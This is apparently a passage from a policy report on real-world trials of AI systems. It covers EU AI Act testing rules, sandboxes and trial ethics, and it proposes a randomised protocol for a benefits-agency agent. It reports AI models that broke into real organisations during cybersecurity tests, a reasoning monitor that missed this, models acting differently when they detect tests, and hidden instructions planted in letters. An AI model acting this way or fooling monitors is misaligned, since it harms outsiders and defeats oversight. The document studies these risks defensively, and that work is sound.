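| Registration | Enter the test in an EU database, with a summary of the plan |
| Length | At most six months, plus six more if the company tells the authority why it needs them |
| Consent | Get informed consent from the test's subjects, who can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted |
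| Reversibility | Make sure people can disregard or reverse what the system recommends or decides |
| Incidents | Report serious ones, then fix the problem or suspend or end the test |
| Results | Tell the authority the final outcomes |

Article 60 does not require a comparison group, a sample size or published results. The plan has to describe a method, but a survey of satisfied users could qualify. An authority might refuse such a plan, but it could also approve it by not responding within 30 days. The European Commission has to specify the details of the plan in separate rules, which could require companies to state how large a harm would have to be for their test to detect it.

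The register also makes less information public than a register of medical trials does. Under Article 71 of the Act, only the authorities and the Commission can see the entries unless the company agrees to make them public. Outsiders therefore may not learn that a test took place or that it went badly. By contrast, the EU requires companies that test drugs to put a summary of the results in a public database, normally within a year of the trial's end.

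### Safeguards that make harm harder to see

The time limit stops a company from calling a permanent rollout a test, but it also restricts what the test can detect. An office that receives 1,000 grant applications a month needs more than nine months to detect a doubling of wrong refusals from 5 to 10 per 1,000, so it would need the extension. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000 within a year, four offices of that size would have to work together. A gradual loss of skill might not appear until after the test ended.

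Asking for consent can unbalance the groups. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the rule that subjects must receive clear information about the test's nature, aims and possible inconvenience before consenting. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, which could mean the clerks, the applicants or both. The office should ask everyone before the draw, because if it asks only the applicants in the assistant's group, those who refuse will drop out of that group and not the other.

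The right to have data deleted creates a similar problem. Suppose each group has 5,000 applicants, and clerks wrongly refuse 25 grants without the assistant and 50 with it. If 25 of those 50 people withdraw in anger and have their data deleted, but nobody in the other group does, the office will find 25 wrong refusals in each group. It could avoid this by keeping an anonymous count of outcomes in each group, which is not personal data.

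Police forces can take part in tests without the subjects' consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the subjects, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. As written, these conditions protect the subjects well, but deleting the data makes it hard to find out later whether the system wrongly flagged anyone.

*Article 60a*, which the amendment added to the EU AI Act, lets each country write its own framework for testing AI in cars, trains, aircraft and now machinery. These frameworks must require an agreed plan, consent and incident reports, but they need not require registration in the EU database or reversible decisions. Requiring reversibility would be difficult because some decisions, such as a car's decision to brake too late, cannot be reversed.

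### Is it easier not to test?

The amendment also postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had so far published only one of the standards needed for high-risk systems.

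Until the new dates, a company can sell a system for welfare decisions without meeting these requirements, although other laws apply. A system put on the market before then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 60 requires a company to have an approved plan and participants' consent if it tests its system on real people before launch, but not if it launches the system without such a test.

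Article 60 also stops applying once a system is on the market. An office that buys a finished assistant can therefore randomise its applications without this approval, but must still follow data protection law and any national rules on ethics review.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, much as in Utah's staged pilots of AI prescribing. The amendment gave EU countries an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one AI sandbox running. They may share a sandbox with other countries. The EU's AI Office may also open one for certain systems built on general-purpose models. A sandbox can include tests on real people, in which case the sandbox plan must include the real-world testing plan.

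*AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the sandbox as a way to settle difficult legal questions before a product goes on sale. An exit report then records the activities and results, which should help the company reach the market faster. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the report can become public only if both the company and the authority agree, and a company whose system did badly has a reason to refuse.

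Draft rules would make annual reports on the sandboxes public, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. This would help, but a summary of a whole programme could leave out the details of a single failure. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) also warns that authorities will have unequal resources and that companies may choose the least strict sandbox.

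On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the principles include procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm, and guidance on collecting and analysing results. The principles are only a recommendation, but the guidance would be a good place to ask for comparison groups.

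### British and American approaches

The UK government's guidance comes much closer to what a trial needs to detect harm. In it, Frontier Economics advises departments to consider randomised designs first, describe the comparison group precisely, set out possible unintended consequences, and evaluate a tool again when it changes significantly or moves to a new setting. One worked example, for an AI system that helps check grant applications, includes the required sample size. However, the guidance isn't binding, and departments don't always follow it. It came out in August 2024, and the government's 20,000-person Copilot experiment began the next month without a comparison group.

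The UK medicines regulator runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026) describes the second phase, from April 2025 to May 2026, as a real-world evaluation that sets up ways to govern AI devices before formal approval. Such an evaluation can help a regulator decide what evidence to require, but it does not replace a trial that compares patients.

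In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 set minimum practices for federal agencies' high-impact AI, such as testing before deployment and assessing likely effects. Agencies could run pilots without all of these practices if the pilots were limited in size and length and the agency's chief AI officer kept track of them. But small pilots can easily miss harm, and agencies know least about a system at this stage. Such an exemption would be safer if agencies had to check a random sample of the pilot's decisions.

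The US standards agency's ARIA programme develops ways to test AI but does not set rules on when organisations must test it. Its field-testing stage lacks a comparison group, so it isn't a suitable model for detecting harm.

### When does a deployment count as research?

US rules for federally funded research define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. If an office tries out an assistant only to decide whether to keep it, the trial may fall outside this definition. The same trial may need an ethics review if the office plans to publish the results for other offices. The applicants face the same risk either way, but the definition gives organisations a reason to keep their results to themselves.

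The risk to applicants would be a better reason for review than the office's intent to publish. If the assistant only suggests a clearer layout for letters, a short internal check is probably enough. If it recommends who gets money for rent, someone outside the office should look at the plan.

### Who has to agree?

When a whole branch gets the assistant, its applicants can't easily avoid it. Under the Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of ethical guidelines for cluster trials, a manager can allow the branch to take part but can't consent on behalf of the people in it. An ethics committee may waive their consent if the trial would otherwise be infeasible and the risk to them is minimal.

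Wrongly refusing a grant can pose more than minimal risk to someone who needs the money. The office could tell all applicants about the trial and let them ask for a decision made without the assistant. Analysts should still count applicants who opt out in the group the draw assigned them to. If one in ten applicants in the assistant's group opted out, the trial would need about a fifth more applications to detect the doubling of wrong refusals.

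Clerks are participants too, because the trial records their mistakes. They may not feel free to say no to their own manager, so someone else should ask for their consent, and managers should not see individual clerks' results.

Bystanders are harder to protect. A pedestrian near a driverless test car and a waiter whose employer follows a chatbot's wrong advice about tips have not agreed to the test. The trial team has to protect them through the trial's design, by leaving out the most dangerous uses, looking for harm to outsiders and setting rules for stopping. Article 60 also makes companies liable, under existing liability law, for any damage their tests cause, including damage to bystanders. But people can claim compensation only if they find out that the test harmed them.

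### Withholding a system, or giving it

Research ethicists usually consider it fair to assign a treatment at random as long as experts are uncertain whether it is better than the alternative, a condition called equipoise. Equipoise can end during a trial, once good evidence favours one option. But if there are too few licences for everyone, a lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served.

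Frontier Economics encourages evaluators to consult an ethics committee, and stresses ethics especially when a trial withholds a system from some people. Giving people a system can be just as unfair, because applicants in the assistant's group bear the risk of its unknown faults and may be poorer or less able to appeal than the people who will benefit from the trial's findings.

If withholding the system seems unacceptable, Frontier Economics suggests giving everyone access and randomly choosing who receives training or encouragement to use it. The groups then differ much less, so the trial needs more cases. Suppose encouragement raises the share of cases in which clerks use the assistant from 40% to 60%, and using it doubles wrong refusals from 5 to 10 per 1,000. The two groups would then have 7 and 8 wrong refusals per 1,000, and the office would need about 117,000 applications in each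 group to detect the difference, compared with 4,700 if one group always used the assistant and the other never did.

### Experimenting on everyone

An organisation that gives everybody an untested system is also experimenting on people, but it learns very little from it. If an office with 12,000 grant applications a year adopts an assistant without a trial, and the assistant raises wrong refusals from 5 to 10 per 1,000, about 60 extra people a year will wrongly lose a grant, and nobody may notice. In a trial with 4,700 applications in each group, about 24 extra people would wrongly lose a grant, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

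Many people still object more to a trial than to an unexamined rollout. In experiments that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in 2019, participants often accepted either of two untested policies for everyone but disapproved of a randomised comparison between them. This reaction has some merit, because a trial exposes people to a risk partly for the benefit of others. That justifies reviewing trials carefully, but it does not make an unexamined rollout any safer.

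People who want to move faster argue that waiting for ethics review can also harm people. If the assistant would cut wrong refusals from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000, about 15 more people would be wrongly refused grants during a six-month wait for approval. In 2007, researchers stopped collecting data for a project to prevent bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units, partly with a checklist, after US officials objected that it lacked proper ethics review. Early the next year, the officials concluded that the hospitals could keep using the checklist without falling under the research rules.

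Delaying a system and rolling it out both risk harm when nobody knows whether it helps or hurts people, so the length of the review should depend on how serious the harm could be. A deadline like the 30 days in Article 60 keeps useful tools from waiting indefinitely. But for systems that could do serious damage, treating the authority's silence as approval is risky, and the authority should have to give an answer.

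*Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes work by the Health Foundation, a British charity, and others to make evaluation faster. Frontier Economics recommends using rapid methods to assess a new tool's immediate effects, then regularly evaluating its effects over the medium and long term. Contracts, permissions and access to data take up much of the time before a trial. Hospitals could shorten this time by agreeing on a standard protocol and having an ethics committee approve it once, so that each new tool needs only a short additional review. They can't shorten the wait for harms that take time to appear, such as the missed cancers in the Swedish mammography trial.

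## What would a field trial of a frontier AI agent require?

In the grants office, the assistant drafts a letter and a clerk decides whether to send it. An agent would send the letter itself, change the applicant's record and go on to the next case. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that an agent can do more damage than a wrong answer would. It can use the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction, expose private information or act beyond its approved scope.

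One frontier model can do many different jobs, so a trial of one job is weak evidence of its performance in another. Its actions can affect people who have never dealt with the office using it. Copies of the model are identical, so they all fail in the same way. Suppose 146 offices each process 1,000 documents a month, and 1% of these are payslips in a new format that the agent always misreads. The agent will make the same mistake 1,460 times a month across all the offices. Clerks would misread some of the payslips too, but not all in the same way, and some clerks would ask a colleague.

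### Tests that reached the real world

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside firm left it connected.

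Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes what three of the models did. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems ran it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

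Anthropic found these incidents in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-out. A fourth incident, from January, was found only in August because the first search had missed some records. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Six of the 141,006 test runs in the first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

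Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

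Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and Anthropic's usual safeguards are on. That is plausible, since an agent in a benefits office has no reason to break into a security company. But Opus 4.7's mistake about the company name could happen in any office. For example, an agent asked to correct one John Smith's income could confidently change the record of a different John Smith.

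### Containment, logs and neighbours

None of the four sets of instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack, and all four were wrong about the internet. Before a trial, someone who did not build the test environment should therefore try to get out of it, for example by sending an email or opening another office's records. They should try again whenever the settings change. The agent's instructions should describe its surroundings truthfully and name the systems it may use.

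A trial can't cut the network connection of an agent that needs one to work, so it has to limit both where the connection leads and what the agent can do through it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took a series of unauthorised actions.

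The trial also needs a complete record of the agent's actions, because its explanations can mislead. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Since the victims had noticed nothing, a trial team can't rely on complaints from outsiders. It should give a contact to each organisation whose systems the agent can reach, and ask it to search its logs on set dates. Public posts can also warn of problems and, like complaints, can at least help auditors decide what to look for. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) automatically sorted large numbers of social media posts and found that complaints about the privacy and security of agents surged after particular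 events and product releases.

### Phases borrowed from medicine

Several proposals would introduce frontier AI in phases, like a new drug. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that field tests could start small and controlled, then gradually expand to reveal new side effects. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) proposes releasing models to trusted partners first, and not releasing them more widely if a risk assessment goes badly. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes three gates: tests on stored cases, then simulated attacks and long tasks, then use alongside real work or on a small part of it, with a quick way to roll back. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends a similar sequence that includes silent testing, where the agent works on real cases but nobody acts on its output.

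Running a trial in phases limits the damage a bad agent can do but, as in Utah's staged acne pilot, doesn't by itself provide a comparison group. Drug developers can assume that a pill stays the same across phases and that one patient's pill rarely affects another patient. Those assumptions may not hold for an agent, because its developer may change it between phases and many copies may work on the same records.

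Someone also needs the power to act on a bad result. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that regulators approve frontier models before release, as they do drugs and aircraft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a testing regime in which the government can block or reverse a deployment that fails testing, but the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a deployment.

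### Agents that companies have already randomised

Companies have run large randomised trials of less powerful agents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, while 345 others worked without it. The trial lasted 17 days, after two weeks in which nobody had the agent. In total, it covered 680,676 chats.

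Across all chats, the agent made service 3.2% faster and had no significant effect on customers' ratings. But only 6% of chats were of the kind it could handle, and in those, ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. That fall lowers the overall average by only about 0.02 points, and ratings for the other chats rose slightly, apparently because workers had more time for them. If Alibaba had looked only at the overall average, it would have missed the problem.

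Supervision worked for only some failures. Workers took over when they chose to or when software flagged a chat. When the agent had met a technical problem it couldn't solve, ratings were about the same as in similar chats without an agent. When the software had flagged an angry customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem was 6 percentage points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers came in too late and made less effort. These comparisons are less reliable than the main ones because they match chats after the event, and chats that make people angry may differ in ways missing from the data.

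The trial measured ratings and repeat contacts, so it would have missed a wrong refund that pleased the customer. Only 17% of chats received a rating. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, without a holdout group.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports another trial, which randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Applicants who spoke to the agent were 12% more likely to get a job offer. Because the trial randomised the applicants themselves, it could also have detected harm to them. The trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), lists a third group that could choose their interviewer. The agent only gathered information, and people made every hiring decision. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025)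 similarly tested an agent that suggests security rules to IT administrators but leaves the work to them.

### A protocol for a benefits agency

Suppose an agency with 160 offices wants to use an agent that reads claimants' letters and payslips and updates their case records, which determine how much money they get. Each office makes about 1,000 updates a month of the kinds that the agent could handle. In about 2% of them, clerks make a serious error, meaning one that would change a payment or reveal private information. The trial could run as follows:

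| Stage | Length | Offices | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment check | 1 month | None | Work on invented records in a copy of the system |
| Silent running | 2 months | 14 | Draft updates from real documents that nobody acts on |
| Limited permissions | 2 months | The same 14 | Change phone numbers and appointments alone, and propose other updates for a clerk to approve |
| Randomised rollout | 6 months | 73 with the agent, 73 without | Make all updates alone, except to bank details |
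| Period without the agent | 1 month | The same 146 | Nothing |
| Holdout | 12 months | 131 with the agent, 15 without | The same as in the rollout |

The agency keeps the model, its instructions and its tools unchanged for the first five stages. *Agentic AI in medicine* recommends that a trial protocol list the agent's version, tools and permissions, and the procedure for human oversight. The agency publishes this list with the trial's outcomes and margin, and the decisions that would follow from each result.

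During **silent running**, the agent drafts updates while clerks do their normal work. Reviewers check 200 cases from each of the 14 offices, comparing the clerk's update with the agent's draft without knowing which is which. With 2,800 cases, they have a better than 80% chance of detecting it if the agent makes twice as many serious errors as the clerks. If they find that it does, the agency stops the trial. This stage can't show how clerks will behave once they rely on the agent, or what the agent will do when its changes take effect.

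**Limited permissions.** *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to sort an agent's decisions by whether a person should review them beforehand, afterwards or not at all. Approval beforehand protects claimants only if clerks read what they approve. To test this, the trial team adds proposed updates for invented claimants that contain deliberate mistakes. If clerks approve more than one in five of these, the agency doesn't count their approval as a safeguard when deciding whether to expand the agent's permissions. The team also practises switching the agent off and restoring 1,000 records.

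**Randomised rollout.** A statistician outside the agency randomly divides the other 146 offices into two groups. The statistician assigns whole offices because clerks and agents in one office work on the same cases. If a claimant moves to another office, an error counts against the office that made it. The main comparison covers every update of a kind the agent may handle, in both groups, whether a clerk or an agent made it. This avoids the dilution that hid the lower ratings at Alibaba.

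### How many offices, and why

The agency sets a margin of 0.5 percentage points, so it will accept the agent only if the trial can rule out a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 2.5%. Across 160 offices, a rise that large would mean 9,600 extra serious errors a year, and claimants should therefore have a say in choosing the margin.

The test is one-sided, because the agency only needs to rule out that the agent is worse. With a 5% risk of wrongly accepting an agent at the margin, the first z value is 1.645 instead of 1.96. The second is still 0.84, for 80% power. The square of their sum is about 6.18. If the agent makes no difference, the number of independent cases needed in each group is

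n = 6.18 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.005² ≈ 9,700

But cases from one office tend to be alike. If reviewers audit 400 cases per office and the intracluster correlation is 0.005, the design effect is

1 + (400 − 1) × 0.005 = 2.995

The trial then needs 9,700 × 2.995, or about 29,000 audited cases in each group. Dividing by 400 gives 73 offices per group. The agency could also choose another balance between offices and audits:

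| Cases audited per office | Offices in each group | Audited cases in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 145 | 14,500 |
| 400 | 73 | 29,200 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 59,000 |

The agency needs at least 49 offices per group, however many audits it does. If the correlation is 0.01 instead of 0.005, it needs 121 offices per group at 400 cases each, more than it has.

### What each result would decide

The one-sided 5% test corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. With 73 offices in each group, possible results include:

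| Errors without the agent | Errors with it | Difference in points (90% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.5 (−0.8 to −0.2) | Expand, except to the holdout offices |
| 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 (−0.3 to 0.3) | Expand, except to the holdout offices |
| 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.3 (−0.04 to 0.6) | No wider use. Clerks approve every change until there is more evidence |
| 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.1) | Withdraw the agent |

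In the third row, the agent may be harmless, but the trial has not ruled out a rise above the margin. An agent that really adds 0.25 points would pass the test about one time in three.

After the six months, the agency switches the agent off everywhere for a month, whatever the result. Reviewers audit 200 more cases in each of the 146 offices. If the offices that had the agent make more errors than those that never had it, their clerks have probably lost some skill. With this many cases, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.6 points. The month also shows whether the offices could cope if they suddenly lost access to the model, as happened to Fable 5's users in June 2026.

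If the agent passes, the agency randomly picks 15 of the offices that had gone without it to wait another year. With a holdout group this small, the agency can reliably detect only a large change, from 2% to about 2.8%, but this is the only part of the plan that could reveal harm that takes a year to develop. At the end of that year, the agency repeats the month without the agent.

### Audits and logs

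Reviewers see the claimant's documents and the final record, but not who made the update. The team removes the times of the changes, because an update at three in the morning would reveal that the agent made it. The review sample includes documents that led to no update, since the agent may have overlooked something. Reviewers also phone a random sample of claimants in both groups, because a record can match the documents and still be wrong.

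A national audit office holds the logs. Its server receives a record of each action as it happens, and neither the agency, the developer nor the agent can change that copy. The audit office compares the agent's log with the database's log. A change that appears only in the database's log means that the agent or someone else has bypassed the logging.

The logs can also reveal harm to people outside a case that a sample would miss. Software checks every change for signs that the agent affected the record of someone outside the case. In six months, the 73 offices make about 438,000 updates. If none of them affects an outsider's record, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 1 in 146,000, provided the cases are independent.

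### Stopping rules

A safety monitoring board pauses the agent in all offices, within an hour, if it

- uses or tries to use a system outside its list
- sends one claimant's information to another
- interferes with the logs or with the means of switching it off.

The pause covers all offices because every copy of the agent has the same faults. The board doesn't have to decide first whether the agent "believed" it was allowed to do these things. That question can take a long time to settle, as Anthropic's two accounts show.

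Each month, the board also compares the rates of serious errors with and without the agent. It pauses the trial if the rate is higher with the agent at p < 0.05, and accepts roughly an 8% risk of a needless pause over six months.

Reviewers would notice a sudden failure much sooner. They audit about 160 cases a day from the offices using the agent and normally find about 3 serious errors. If a new payslip format pushed the error rate to 10% in every office, they would find about 16. Because an agent repeats the same mistake across offices, its mistakes are widespread, but a frequent one is also easy to notice if the reviewers work through each day's cases promptly. A mistake that needs a rare trigger could still go unnoticed for months.

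### Who pays?

The stages together need about 118,000 audits. If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every case and each cost $40 an hour, the audits cost about $2.4 million. That is a little over $1 for each of the 1.9 million updates the agency makes in a year. The logs, the statistician and the board would add to the total.

The agency and the developer could both pay into a fund that the audit office controls. The audit office would hire the reviewers and publish the results. The developer would have to keep the agreed version available, but would have no vote on the outcomes, the reviewers or the report.

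Finding skilled people may be a bigger obstacle than money. The researcher who described the Active Site laboratory trial for METR found people who can organise such a trial especially hard to get. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. The researcher suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions, or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

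### What this trial could not show

**Catastrophes.** Suppose the agent might wipe all the records in an office. During the rollout, 73 offices use it for half a year, which makes 36.5 office-years. If no office loses its records, the true rate could still be as high as 8% per office per year, or 13 offices a year across the agency. If the same fault would strike every office at once, the rollout is closer to a single six-month observation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch. By the exact version of the rule of three, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

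For such events, the agency has to rely on safeguards that work even if the agent is unsafe, such as backups it cannot reach and an hourly cap on how many records it can change.

A trial may miss misuse by outsiders, because fraudsters may not attack the agent until many agencies use it and someone has worked out how. They might then hide instructions in a letter that make the agent raise a payment. Red-teamers can try this during the trial, but Paskov and colleagues report that researchers can't recruit the attackers they worry about most and have to use students or professionals instead. One of their interviewees also warned that even if researchers find that one route doesn't benefit an attacker, other routes still might.

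Some developers give a new model to defenders first to gain time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview as this kind of head start. In its analysis, attackers stay one model generation behind while defenders start to repair their systems. The calculation uses estimates of what each model can do, so it explains why a head start could help but doesn't measure how many attacks the release prevented.

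A model may behave better when it detects a test, or worse if it concludes that its environment isn't real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but always after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain what they would have done on the real internet. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

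A field trial uses real cases, which makes it harder for an agent to recognize as a test. But a capable agent might notice that nobody uses its drafts during silent running, or learn from a published protocol when the trial will end. The agency can reduce the difference between the trial and later use by permanently auditing a random sample of cases in the same way as during the trial. It still can't rule out an agent that waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave.

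A trial in one organization can miss effects on a whole market. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, applicants who spoke to the AI interviewer got more job offers. If the number of jobs is fixed, some of those offers would otherwise have gone to applicants who spoke to a person, and the advantage could disappear if every applicant spoke to the AI. A trial in one government agency also can't show what happens when claimants use their own AI agents to write to the agency's, or when every agency depends on the same two or three models.

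### Releases that nobody can reverse

Every stage of this protocol assumes that someone can withdraw the agent. This assumption holds for a model on the developer's own servers, because users only send it requests and the developer can refuse them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives each user a complete copy. The user can run it offline, pass it on, and train it further to remove its safeguards. The copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original, and the developer does not know where they are.

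A stopping rule for such a model is useless after release, so a trial has to come first, while the developer still controls the model. The trial has to include versions whose safeguards testers have deliberately removed. The agency's trial could show that a published model works well in the agency's own offices, but it would provide almost no evidence about what a stranger might do with another copy.

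### Is such a trial too slow?

The median gap between a leading company's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026). At that rate, a leading company would release about seven models in the 11 months the agency would wait for its main result. The US government's voluntary pre-release review is meant to last about 30 days, which is enough for a containment check and some silent running but not for a randomised comparison.

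This objection is right about releasing a model, since no company will hold one back for 11 months while its competitors release theirs unless the law requires it. But the agency, unlike the company, can keep using an older model. Much of what it learns from the trial also does not depend on the version, such as whether clerks read what they approve and whether the switch-off works. Once the offices, reviewers and logs are in place, the agency can also use them to compare a new version with the old one.

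When a question changes faster than any study can answer it, faster methods have to supplement trials. Paskov and colleagues suggest combining trial results with forecasts and scenarios, and basing policy on several kinds of study. The METR author adds that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because developing them can take months.

### Does waiting cost more than it saves?

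If the agent would halve serious errors from 2% to 1%, delaying its use also harms people. Compared with giving the agent to all 160 offices at once, the whole protocol leaves offices without it for a combined total of about 1,560 months. At 10 avoidable errors per office per month, the delay would result in about 15,600 more serious errors.

Suppose instead that the agent doubles serious errors and the agency introduces it everywhere without a trial. It adds 3,200 errors a month, so in five months it does as much damage as the trial's delay would have in the better case. Without a comparison group, the agency could easily take longer than that to notice.

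The agency can also shorten the delay, half of which is the five months before the rollout. It could skip some of that time if the agent only writes drafts or makes changes that a clerk can easily undo.

### Proof before protection?

The most important objection comes from Casper and colleagues, who write about regulation in general, not field trials. They argue that if governments wait for rigorous evidence of harm before regulating AI, they may protect people too late. When California considered a bill on frontier AI in 2024, for example, several members of Congress opposed it partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues compare such arguments with those of tobacco and fossil fuel interests, which spent decades asking for more research.

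They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Subtle effects on society are harder to measure than a model's benchmark score, so researchers study them less. And much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

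Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which require developers to do things like register models, report incidents, pay for independent risk assessments or document how they would shut a system down. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the evidence. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for process rules and judged that the European Union had fully met nine, and the United Kingdom and the United States one each.

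Casper and colleagues may underestimate the drawbacks of process rules. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, but 15 duties together could burden a small developer, and a detailed report on a dangerous capability can help people who want to misuse it. The two sides also agree more than the comparison with tobacco suggests. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the best-known call for evidence-based AI policy, also asked for a registry and incident reports, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

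The objection is strong against anyone who would use the protocol above as an excuse to wait. A regulator can require logs, incident reports and a working off switch without knowing whether the agent raises the rate of serious errors by 0.5 points, because the 2026 break-ins alone are enough evidence for those measures. The trial's high standard of proof applies to the agency, which has to show that the agent is safe enough before expanding its use, and claimants should not have to prove that it harmed them before anyone sets limits.
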